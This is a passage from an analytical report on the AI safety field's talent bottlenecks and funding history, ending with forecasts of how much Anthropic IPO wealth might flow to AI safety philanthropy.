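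Research managers can ease the shortage by taking over planning and day-to-day support, which leaves senior researchers free to give scientific advice. But 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports that these jobs are hard to fill. They require management skills and familiarity with the research, and people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves.

Experienced operations staff are scarce for a similar reason. A good head of operations sets up the hiring, finance and management an organisation needs to take on several more researchers, so leaving that post empty can delay those hires. The April review found that employers tend to meet either committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in the mission. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff among the hardest people to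 find. Most training programmes select for research ability, so they do little to produce experienced operations staff.

The case for a shortage of founders is weaker. Funders usually back only founders who have built a reputation through research, which filters out good managers who aren't researchers. But the April review found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage, and no incubator had published figures showing that it lacked promising founders.

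### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 for starting more AI safety organisations, because existing ones could not grow fast enough to absorb the people who wanted to join. He had just co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and thought its applicants alone could staff several more organisations.

Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covered those who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method and that founding an organisation had biased him.

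One objection was that a new organisation would also need mentors, who were already scarce. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to mentor by doing it. He thought many fairly junior researchers would be competent supervisors if given the chance, because they had managed people elsewhere or had good research instincts. He also thought little would be lost if an organisation failed, since most of its staff would otherwise not have been working on safety, and they would take their new skills elsewhere. He did not see independent research as a substitute, because few people with families or established careers would accept the insecurity.

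Hobbhahn called for the field to grow roughly tenfold every two years, but by McAleese's count it less than tripled between 2022 and 2025. Founders started at least 15 technical organisations in 2024, and training programmes expanded. That expansion has shortened the queue but also moved it to a later stage. People who would once have struggled to find a fellowship can now finish one and then struggle to find a job.

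Hobbhahn's career supports his point about mentors. He went through MATS, and one respondent to MATS's alumni survey said that Apollo would not exist without the programme. He has since mentored MATS fellows. So new organisations can create supervisors, but a newcomer needs at least a few years to become one. His estimate of the gap may have been wrong, but people interviewed in late 2025 described the same basic problem, with more emphasis on supervision.

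### A shortage of talent and a surplus of applicants

Rejected applicants often doubt that the field is short of people. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, one reader complained that organisations encourage everyone to apply and then reject almost all of them. The reader argued that an organisation can't be short of talent if it has even one qualified candidate and still leaves the job open.

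Good evidence supports part of this complaint. One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* received 670 applications for a single job, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to move forward, though other posts stayed empty for months. Programmes also have fewer places than people they want to admit, as shown by MATS's summer 2026 waiting list, which had 63 people on it, one for every two who received an offer.

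Hiring managers have also found that some candidates send AI-written CVs tailored so closely to the job that they can't discuss the experience listed. Others had impressive careers but did badly in work trials. A large applicant pool may include few people who can do the job, and a manager who spends 30 seconds on each CV will miss some of them.

Both sides can be right because "qualified" has two meanings. An applicant may be able to do good work after six months of guidance, while the employer needs someone who can do it without guidance. Hobbhahn's two figures, 2 and 20, reflect this difference. The field can have a surplus of people who need guidance and still be short of people who don't. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the Coefficient Giving post, gave a similar explanation in the comments. His team had hired people straight from university who did very well, but it could take on only a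 limited number without more experienced managers.

This also helps explain how a fellowship can reject 97% of applicants and still have empty places. Each mentor needs fellows who fit a particular project and can make progress with the few hours of help available. Even when many applicants are good, a mentor may find none who are suitable.

Slow and cautious hiring is a better explanation than lack of supervision for why experienced professionals have so much trouble, since they need less supervision. Seven of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* thought hiring in the field was conservative, and the interviewers heard of employers who would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional skill. A bad hire can do serious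 damage in a team of ten, but leaving a post empty also does harm, and an eight-month process suggests that some employers give that harm too little weight. Applicants also lose time. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and almost all of those hours lead to nothing.

### When applications triple

A made-up example shows how supervision limits the response to a surge in interest. Suppose 1,000 people apply for fellowships in a year. The field has 20 supervisors who can each take five newcomers, so there are 100 places. Four in five fellows then get safety jobs, as at MATS. The next year, applications triple to 3,000 and stay there, while the number of supervisors grows by a quarter every year.

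| Year | Applications | Supervisors | Places | Acceptance rate | Fellows who get jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 10% | 80 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | 125 | 4% | 100 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 31 | 156 | 5% | 125 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 39 | 195 | 7% | 156 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 49 | 244 | 8% | 195 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 61 | 305 | 10% | 244 |

In the first year of the surge, 2,000 extra applications produce only 20 extra researchers. Those researchers start work about a year after applying, once they have waited for the fellowship, completed it and found a job. The number of fellowship places takes five years to triple. The number of people starting work each year does not catch up with the original rise in interest until about year six, when the fellows who fill those places find jobs.

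The result depends heavily on who applies. If 1% of the 2,000 extra applicants were experienced researchers who could work unsupervised, hiring them directly would add another 20 people, as many as the first year's growth in supervisors. If five of those 20 also began supervising, they would create 25 more fellowship places. A hundred more students would not add anyone in the short run, because supervisors have no room for them.

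The example is optimistic in assuming that employers can hire four-fifths of all fellows however many there are, since new employees need supervision too. But it may be pessimistic about mentors, who could each take more fellows if research managers or AI tools saved them time.

People who succeed take about one to two years to go from interest to a research job, and established machine-learning researchers often take less than a year. Someone who became interested when the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July 2026 had missed the deadline for MATS's autumn programme by seven weeks. ERA's *About the Fellowship* listed interviews for the winter 2027 fellowship in late September and early October, so a well-prepared person could still have applied there and might start a job in the second half of 2027. A student who began with an introductory course in summer 2026 is more likely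 to start one in 2028. The field as a whole takes longer to respond, probably several years, because most of the people who respond to a surge of interest have to wait for others to become able to supervise them.

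## How much money has followed, and from whom

Donors gave AI safety about $9 million in 2017, and the largest of them expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Giving fell after 2021, just before ChatGPT's release brought in more people seeking grants, and has grown fastest since 2024. Most of the new money comes from funders who were worried about AI long before the public was.

### A yearly series and its definitions

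No organisation publishes a yearly total for the whole field. The table joins the best available figures, which count different things.

| Year | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9M | An estimate for the whole field |
| 2019 | About $40M | Spending by donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good |
| 2021 | $82M | Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety |
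| 2023 | About $46M | Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety |
| 2024 | $168M | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351M | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1,000M | The same, as forecast in September |

The 2017 figure, from 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, can't include that year's largest grant. Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Adding it would more than quadruple the total, but it belongs there only if OpenAI was a safety organisation in 2017.

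Estimates for 2024 differ even more, although they all describe one funder. Open Philanthropy's public database showed about $28 million for technical safety, while the organisation at first estimated about $50 million. Now called Coefficient Giving, it reports $168 million. The new figure adds security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other support for the field's growth), and probably some grants that were never in the database.

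80,000 Hours reports over $400 million for 2025, a figure Coefficient Giving shared privately. The public database shows a similar total, $409 million, but only if you combine a fund for AI with one for catastrophic risks in general. The $351 million in the table covers less. Coefficient Giving's description of that figure doesn't mention AI policy, which may explain the difference.

The database is incomplete for 2026, so the fall in giving it shows is unreliable. By 1 November it listed 88 grants from those two funds, worth $287 million, but Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. The database omits Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to expand alignment research.

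Only the last three rows share a definition, so they are the best evidence of growth. By that measure, giving doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by the middle of 2026.

The fall after 2021 is partly due to how Open Philanthropy counted multi-year grants. It counted them in full in the year it made them, as with the 2021 grant of $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Spreading that grant evenly would lower the 2021 figure by about $9 million, but the drop by 2023 would still be large.

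The Survival and Flourishing Fund has distributed money for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn since 2019. Its website shows $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. A separate tally of its announcements gives $42 million, $24 million and $35 million for the same years, so it is unclear whether giving rose or fell in 2024. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes 86% of the 2025 total, or about $30 million, to AI.

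### The squeeze of 2023 and 2024

The clearest record of growing demand for funding comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, most of them concerned with AI. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that applications averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

The fund's income did not keep up. It paid out about $12 million in 2022, or $1 million a month, and its managers hoped to continue at that rate. On 3 July 2023 it had $993,000 in reserve, enough for about one more month.

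In August, Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund who posts as Linch (2023), wrote that it would need $6.2 million for grants and running costs over the next six months. Individual donors would probably give $700,000, and Open Philanthropy had promised to add two dollars for each dollar they gave. The total would be $2.1 million, which left the fund $4.1 million short.

Linch thought donations were low mainly because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, which left other organisations looking for money too. Falls in technology shares and cryptocurrencies had probably also made donors poorer. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% to 45% of the fund's money in 2022, replaced its guaranteed support with a temporary match because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent.

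Demand rose partly because training programmes were growing. Oliver Habryka, another manager, said that many people from MATS were applying for money to continue the research they had begun there. These applications were better than usual and needed quick decisions.

The managers had already raised their funding bar at the end of 2022. By their own ratings, 28% of the grants they made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. In 2023 they also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared it. Some applicants did not know this, and one who had applied in April reported emailing twice over four months without a reply.

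The fund's managers held back grants they had already judged worth making, which is evidence that money was short. Some people doubted this. A commenter on *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* pointed out that the fund had $2 million in the bank, though that covered only two months of grants. A better objection is that applications overstate demand, because the fund was also receiving more spam, but that doesn't explain why managers held back grants they had already approved of.

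By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million in response to the appeal, which the match turned into $3.3 million. Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months. Yet *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) cites a September estimate by the same manager of a remaining gap of $450,000 a month. The two assessments can both be right, since $3.3 million was only a little over half of the target.

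Donors had used up the whole $3.5 million match by 21 December, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). Much of that money was not new to the field, however. Open Philanthropy said in the update that it would otherwise probably have spent the matching money on other grants with similar aims.

Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with about $5 million to give, received 600 applications. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave far more in 2023 than in 2022 on either set of figures, and Open Philanthropy planned to raise its giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million. The shortage of funding was therefore worst for individuals and small projects, and it came from donors' choices about where to give as well as from their losses.

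There is less evidence for 2024. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) shows that giving by effective altruism funders across all causes fell steadily after 2022, although data added later changed some of the conclusions. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to spend $8.4 million in 2024, well below the $12 million a year its managers had wanted. Coefficient Giving's $168 million suggests that larger organisations had an easier year. Without a comparable figure for 2023, outsiders can't tell when its giving began to recover.

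### Old funders and new donors

Manifund, a charitable funding platform, keeps a public list of the field's funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table uses the 1 November 2026 version. Many of the amounts are estimates, and those for 2026 include money that funders had not yet given.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
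| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M |

The totals are about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both are somewhat too high, because money that passes through two funders is counted twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for 46% of the increase. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, account for another 16%.

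The July version, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), concluded from similar numbers that AI's new prominence had so far brought in little money from newly convinced people, since all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for years.

The funding sources of some apparent newcomers support that conclusion. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, names Tallinn and Moskovitz among its first donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round was nearly twice the size of its 2025 giving because Moskovitz joined and supplied $29 million. Tallinn supplied $34 million, almost exactly what the fund had recommended the year before.

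The couple behind Good Ventures have funded AI safety since 2015, and the rise in its AI giving is partly a change in timing. Good Ventures has decided to give sooner to several causes, including $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations between 2026 and 2028. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) explains that Good Ventures expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years and wants to create projects that future donors can support.

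Listing the organisations that direct money weakens the bulletin's argument, because the money often comes from other donors. A new donor's gift through Longview, for example, looks like growth at an existing funder. Astralis, which supports work in Europe and Asia, pools money from more than a dozen donors. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, across all causes. None of these organisations says how many of its donors became interested only recently. Outsiders can see little money from newly interested donors, but the true amount could be larger.

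The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which pledged in March 2026 to give at least $1 billion within a year. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million, including about $2 million in two AI safety grants, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation's earlier promise of $25 billion had no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

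Most of the $1 billion is for other purposes, especially health research. The programme closest to AI safety, which the foundation calls AI resilience, also covers children's use of AI and natural disease outbreaks. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. The $250 million in the table is a guess, because nobody outside the foundation can yet trace the money.

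Other forecasts are shaky too. The bulletin's forecast for Longview fell from $350 million in July to $200 million in November. The first figure came from doubling the apparent growth in Longview's published total during the first half of the year, and the second came from recruitment material that Longview has since removed. The November table lists $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, while the estimate in *Trace*, Manifund's donations database, is $25 million.

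Long-established general foundations have barely entered the field. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings between leading scientists on AI risk. Others fund AI work with different aims, such as the partners in the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, who are mainly interested in human rights, democracy and social justice. Counting such money as AI safety funding would make the field look more mainstream without increasing the funding for research on loss of control.

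### Money from governments, companies and investors

Governments became major spenders in 2023, when Britain announced £100 million (about US$125 million) for the taskforce that grew into its AI Security Institute. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million (about US$74 million) into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Canada has budgeted C$50 million (about US$37 million) over five years for its own institute, and Australia A$29.9 million (about US$20 million) over four.

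Much of this money pays for the institutes' own staff and for programmes that officials have designed. A researcher with an unusual idea can't easily apply for it, and a group campaigning for stricter laws has little chance of getting any. Government spending can increase the need for philanthropy. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that the British, American and European testing bodies need outside experts to carry out their basic duties. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to strengthen that expertise.

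Some projects mix public and private money. The backers of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million, include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but the institute has not published how much each contributed. Individual recipients also combine sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, two other philanthropic funders, a university centre and a fund backed by AI companies. Adding announcements like this to the funders' own totals would count the same money twice.

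That company-backed fund, the AI Safety Fund, has awarded about $9 million in two rounds. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the second group of grantees came from more than 100 proposals. Companies spend far more on their own safety teams. An estimate updated in January 2025 put the cost of safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at about $32 million a year. The estimate was based on $400,000 to $600,000 per person at the three larger companies and $300,000 at Conjecture. At the larger companies' rates, the 373 people whom Glass.ai counted would cost $150 million to $220 million a year. The companies choose what their teams research and can decide not to publish the results.

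Investors have put about $268 million into five start-ups that work on AI security or interpretability. Protect AI raised $108.5 million of that before the security company Palo Alto Networks bought it. Investors expect a return, so these companies need something to sell. Protecting a bank's AI system can be a good business, but training new researchers or assessing a government's safety plan usually isn't.

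Coefficient Giving now also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, though it still regards grants as its main tool. It normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it doesn't profit when its policy grants affect those companies.

### Does money follow attention?

A dataset compiled in 2026 compares the history of funding with that of research. It sorts 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, new organisations and major papers, into 18 areas of work, and it also counts papers on arXiv. Its compiler concluded that money and research attention rarely arrive together and are often years apart.

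The compiler also argued that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. This can only refer to annual amounts, because over the whole period the dataset lists about $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave AI safety about $80 million. That is less than the roughly $125 million Britain announced for its taskforce, but Britain did not spend all of that in 2023. Britain's AI safety institute has a budget of about £50 million (about $62 million) a year, which is less than the three funders gave in 2023.

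The claim does not hold after 2023. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025 combined. Even if governments had spent their entire $339 million in those two years, it would be about two-thirds of that amount. The $339 million also overstates what governments spent in the period, because some of their programmes run for longer and the British figure includes the whole Alignment Project, which companies and charities partly funded.

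The dataset missed this because it relies on itemised public grants and includes only 79 of them. Coefficient Giving's public database lists 232 grants for 2025 alone. Government programmes are easier to find because ministers announce them in large round sums. Some government money must also be missing, such as ordinary university grants that support safety research, but the missing amount would have to be very large to reverse the result.

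The second claim is that interpretability received about 37 times as much attention, measured in papers, as its funding would predict. The compiler used the field's average number of papers per grant dollar to estimate how many papers interpretability's grants should have produced, then compared that estimate with the actual number. Interpretability had $1.04 million in itemised grants. The arXiv search found 1,189 interpretability papers over the five years, rising from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025.

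That works out at less than $900 per paper, which is less than a researcher at an AI company earns in a week, so the papers clearly had other funding. Most safety papers come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations, so universities and companies pay many of the salaries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ interpretability researchers whose pay never appears as a grant. Grants for an organisation's general support don't count towards any one research area either.

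Even counting only grants, the dataset's total for interpretability is too low. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, $2.6 million for interpretability, two and a half times that total. Adding this grant cuts the ratio from 37 to about 11. Adding the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, would bring it below 1, meaning that money was ahead of attention. Goodfire's money is an investment, and much of it may be unspent. But because one or two omissions can reverse the result, it is weak evidence about whether interpretability is short of funds.

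Similar problems affect areas where funding seems to have grown faster than the number of papers. Itemised funding for testing models for dangerous abilities rose from zero before 2024 to about $97 million, but $76 million of that is for government bodies in Canada, Australia, Europe and the United States. Funding for AI governance rose 46-fold between 2018 and 2023 on one measure, while the number of papers rose more slowly. Governance researchers often write for officials rather than for arXiv, so counting papers misses much of the work this money funded.

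The broader idea that money and research move at different speeds holds up better. The dataset's chart for the whole field ends in 2024, when Open Philanthropy's funding was $28 million, about a third of its 2021 peak, and annual safety papers had risen sixfold. Using the $168 million figure instead would show funding doubling over the same period, partly because of its wider definition, but papers still grew faster.

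The number of safety papers on arXiv grew fastest in 2024, by 146%. Coefficient Giving's commitments are on course to grow fastest in 2026, by about 185%, which suggests that the field's main funder lags researchers by roughly two years. That estimate uses three years of figures from one organisation, which doesn't mention the growth in papers among its reasons for giving more.

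## From a donor's wealth to a grant: the steps and the delays

Most of the money that had reached AI safety by 2026 came from people who had worried about AI for years. The largest group of potential new donors is the founders and staff of Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026. Most of them can't yet sell or give away the bulk of their shares, and becoming free to do so is only one of the steps between becoming rich and funding research.

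### The steps

Technology fortunes usually begin as shares in a private company. The shares may be worth a lot at the price investors paid in the latest funding round, but their owners can't easily turn them into cash until the company arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange. After a listing, insiders are normally bound by a lockup, a period during which they have agreed not to sell most of their shares. Lockups customarily last 180 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

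The next step is choosing a cause, which people with demanding jobs tend to put off. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, says many very rich people give little or nothing in the early years because they are busy and the decision takes time. AI company staff who want to fund AI safety already know the subject, but they still have to find out which research group would make good use of $5 million.

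Donors need an adviser or their own staff for that. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July 2026, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want their philanthropy to be effective, want to spend the money in their lifetimes, and don't want to employ many people. He thinks they can usually manage two of these. Donors can avoid the problem by giving through an organisation that already has the staff. Coefficient Giving, for example, invites donations from anyone planning to give more than $250,000 a year. But Berger, its chief executive, told the same audience that he expected well under half of the new money to follow the lead of organisations like his. Some of the other donors will have to hire their own people, which takes longer.

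The donor can make a first grant only after these steps. Later grants should come faster because the donor has already settled on a cause and an adviser. Later grants can also be far larger. The first AI safety grant from Good Ventures' money, in 2015, was about $1.2 million.

### Donor-advised funds

Many donors first put their money into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor contributes cash or shares, takes the tax deduction straight away, and recommends later where the money should go. The law sets no deadline for passing it on. Donors who give shares that have risen in value also avoid capital gains tax on the increase, so someone with a windfall has a good reason to fill the account before deciding what to support.

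Americans hold over $300 billion in donor-advised funds, according to Fortune (2026). About a quarter of the money leaves these accounts each year, although a substantial part only moves to another donor-advised fund. Reich calls the arrangement a scandal. The organisation that holds the account earns fees on the balance, so it has an incentive to keep the money invested. Wealth advisers are promoting these funds to Anthropic staff. Berger is less worried, and put the average payout at around 20% a year, compared with about 5% at a typical private foundation, where the law requires a minimum.

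Ignoring investment returns, an account that pays out 20% of its balance each year falls to about half of the original gift after three years. At 5% a year, this takes more than 13 years. Donor-advised funds are therefore fairly quick on average, but Reich noted that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years, and others leave the money there for life. Anthropic's donors are mostly young and have full-time jobs, so it is tempting for them to put off the decision.

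Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, one of the donor-advised fund companies that work with Anthropic, expects the opposite. He told the Associated Press (via KSL) that people working in AI can already see its effects and are giving now. Daffy benefits when they open accounts, and a donor can open an account without making a grant.

### Anthropic from its founding to its lockups

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2025 the company offered to buy back shares from people who had worked there for at least two years. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that each could sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion.

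A much larger sale followed in February 2026, when current and former staff could sell up to $6 billion of shares. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion. Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. Nine months later the company was worth about four times as much, so staff who kept their shares did well. A donor who expects such growth can argue that waiting will leave more to give, so a rising share price may delay donations even when staff are free to sell.

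On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that the lockup has several stages. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that they must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

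For most holders, the lockup ends on 17 May 2027, 180 days after the prospectus, or earlier if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter 2027 results before then. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, based on an earlier version of the prospectus, lists up to 3 billion shares for release at that point, compared with 316 million on the first day of trading. Until then, many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares.

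The founders have to wait longer, because their lockup can last until 18 November 2027, though some of their shares may come free around May. The lockup limits how much they can give in total, but they could start giving sooner with cash from the offering itself. According to Astera's Russian-language report *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, each founder planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in the offering. At $83 a share, that would bring in about $280 million each before tax, or nearly $2 billion for the seven of them, which is roughly what all the funders on Manifund's list expected to give AI safety in 2026.

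### Three sources of Anthropic money

The charitable money connected with Anthropic has three sources, which differ in who controls them and when they can pay out. The values below are at the offer price and are based on figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which drew on the company's filings, the Associated Press and estimates by TechCrunch.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who decides | When most of it can move |
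|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | By November 2027 |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | About $66 billion | Each employee | From spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder can change their mind without breaking a contract. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

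Anthropic's staff matching programme is more generous than most. About half of employees take part. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about $2.30 per dollar. Employees choose the causes, so the match increases their gifts but doesn't direct them towards AI safety.

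Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and gave it 5% of the company's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set level. TechCrunch reported that this level is the offer price, so the first increase could come at about $124.50 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* lists possible uses, including donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups and help with AI's effects on workers. It also reports that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns, which rules out some AI policy work. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but found the plans too abstract to discuss.

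All three sources consist of shares, so their value changes daily. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026. At the offer price, the pledges were worth about three times as much, although the founders had promised nothing more. Each $10 change in the share price now changes the pledges' value by more than $13 billion. The price reached $115 on the first day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

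None of these promises is specific to AI safety. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has spoken of supporting disease research and sharing AI's prosperity around the world. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to a savings programme for American children. Many staff are interested in global health or animal welfare.

The company's own recent gifts are just as varied. It pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is closer to AI safety, but it is political spending rather than charity.

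### Estimates of how much will reach AI safety

The best-known forecast of total giving comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff counted about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, $90 billion for the Anthropic founders' pledges and $60 billion for Anthropic's staff. If the donors gave away 10% of this $370 billion each year, they would give $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors gave 15%, the annual figure would be around $100 billion.

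Ransohoff wrote in May, when investors valued Anthropic at about $900 billion, and assumed that the founders owned 13% of it. The $112 billion valuation of their pledges at the offer price implies that they own about 9%, but the company's higher value more than makes up for the smaller stake. Replacing her Anthropic figures with those at the offer price, and adding the Public Benefit Fund, raises the total to almost $470 billion.

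The 10% spending rate is the weaker assumption. Reich said that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would turn the $370 billion into $4 billion to $6 billion annually. This comparison is probably too harsh, because he seems to mean a share of everything the rich own, while Ransohoff's 10% applies to money already promised to charity. Hughes-Smith (2026) also doubted her figures in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, citing the record of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth.

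Berger considers 10% a reasonable guess for donors who expect AI to change the world soon, though he thinks the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests. TNW describes his own estimate of $40 billion a year as essentially Ransohoff's model, restated by the organisation that expects to benefit most, so it doesn't add independent support.

Ransohoff's forecast covers every cause, but even a small share of the money would transform AI safety. If donors gave the field 5% of $37 billion, it would receive about $1.9 billion a year, slightly more than Manifund's estimate of the field's total funding in 2026.

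PierreChuzeville (2026) tried to estimate AI safety's share directly in *AI safety philanthropic capital*. The model's main result leaves out money from Anthropic's staff and combines the founders' money with the OpenAI Foundation's. It projects that annual funding for AI safety will rise from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, with slightly more than half coming from the founders. It also estimates that the field could use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money well and could not absorb the full amount until 2033.

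The jump in 2028 makes sense, because the founders' lockup lasts until late 2027. But the model's figures for the field are already out of date. It starts at $220 million for 2025, while Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year. Coefficient Giving also expects to commit more in 2026 than the model's estimate of what the whole field can use in 2028.

A more sceptical calculation, published before the listing, started from a guess that Anthropic's founders held 10% of the company, staff about 25% and outside investors the rest. It then used guesses for the share of each group's holdings that would be spent on good AI safety work: 17% for the founders, 14% for the staff and 3.5% for the investors. That comes to about 7% of the company, or $105 billion at a value of $1.5 trillion.

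The sceptic's $105 billion estimate includes 17% of the founders' holdings, about a fifth of what they have pledged, and the author called the percentages quick guesses. Donors could spend that total over decades. About a third of it would come from investors, who share no pledge or matching scheme. A critic of the calculation was more pessimistic and expected most Anthropic donations to fund inoffensive research of the kind AI companies already do.

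Conflicts of interest could also keep some of the money from reaching obvious recipients. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Other nonprofits will take the money. Epoch AI, for example, accepts funding from AI companies.

These estimates allow a wide range of outcomes. If the owners of Ransohoff's $370 billion spend 1% a year and give a fifth of that to AI safety, the field gets about $0.7 billion a year. If $105 billion is available and donors spend 10% of it a year, the field gets more than $10 billion. A few billion dollars a year by the end of the decade is plausible, but it depends on decisions that most of the donors haven't made.

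### Good Ventures, the Future Fund and the OpenAI Foundation

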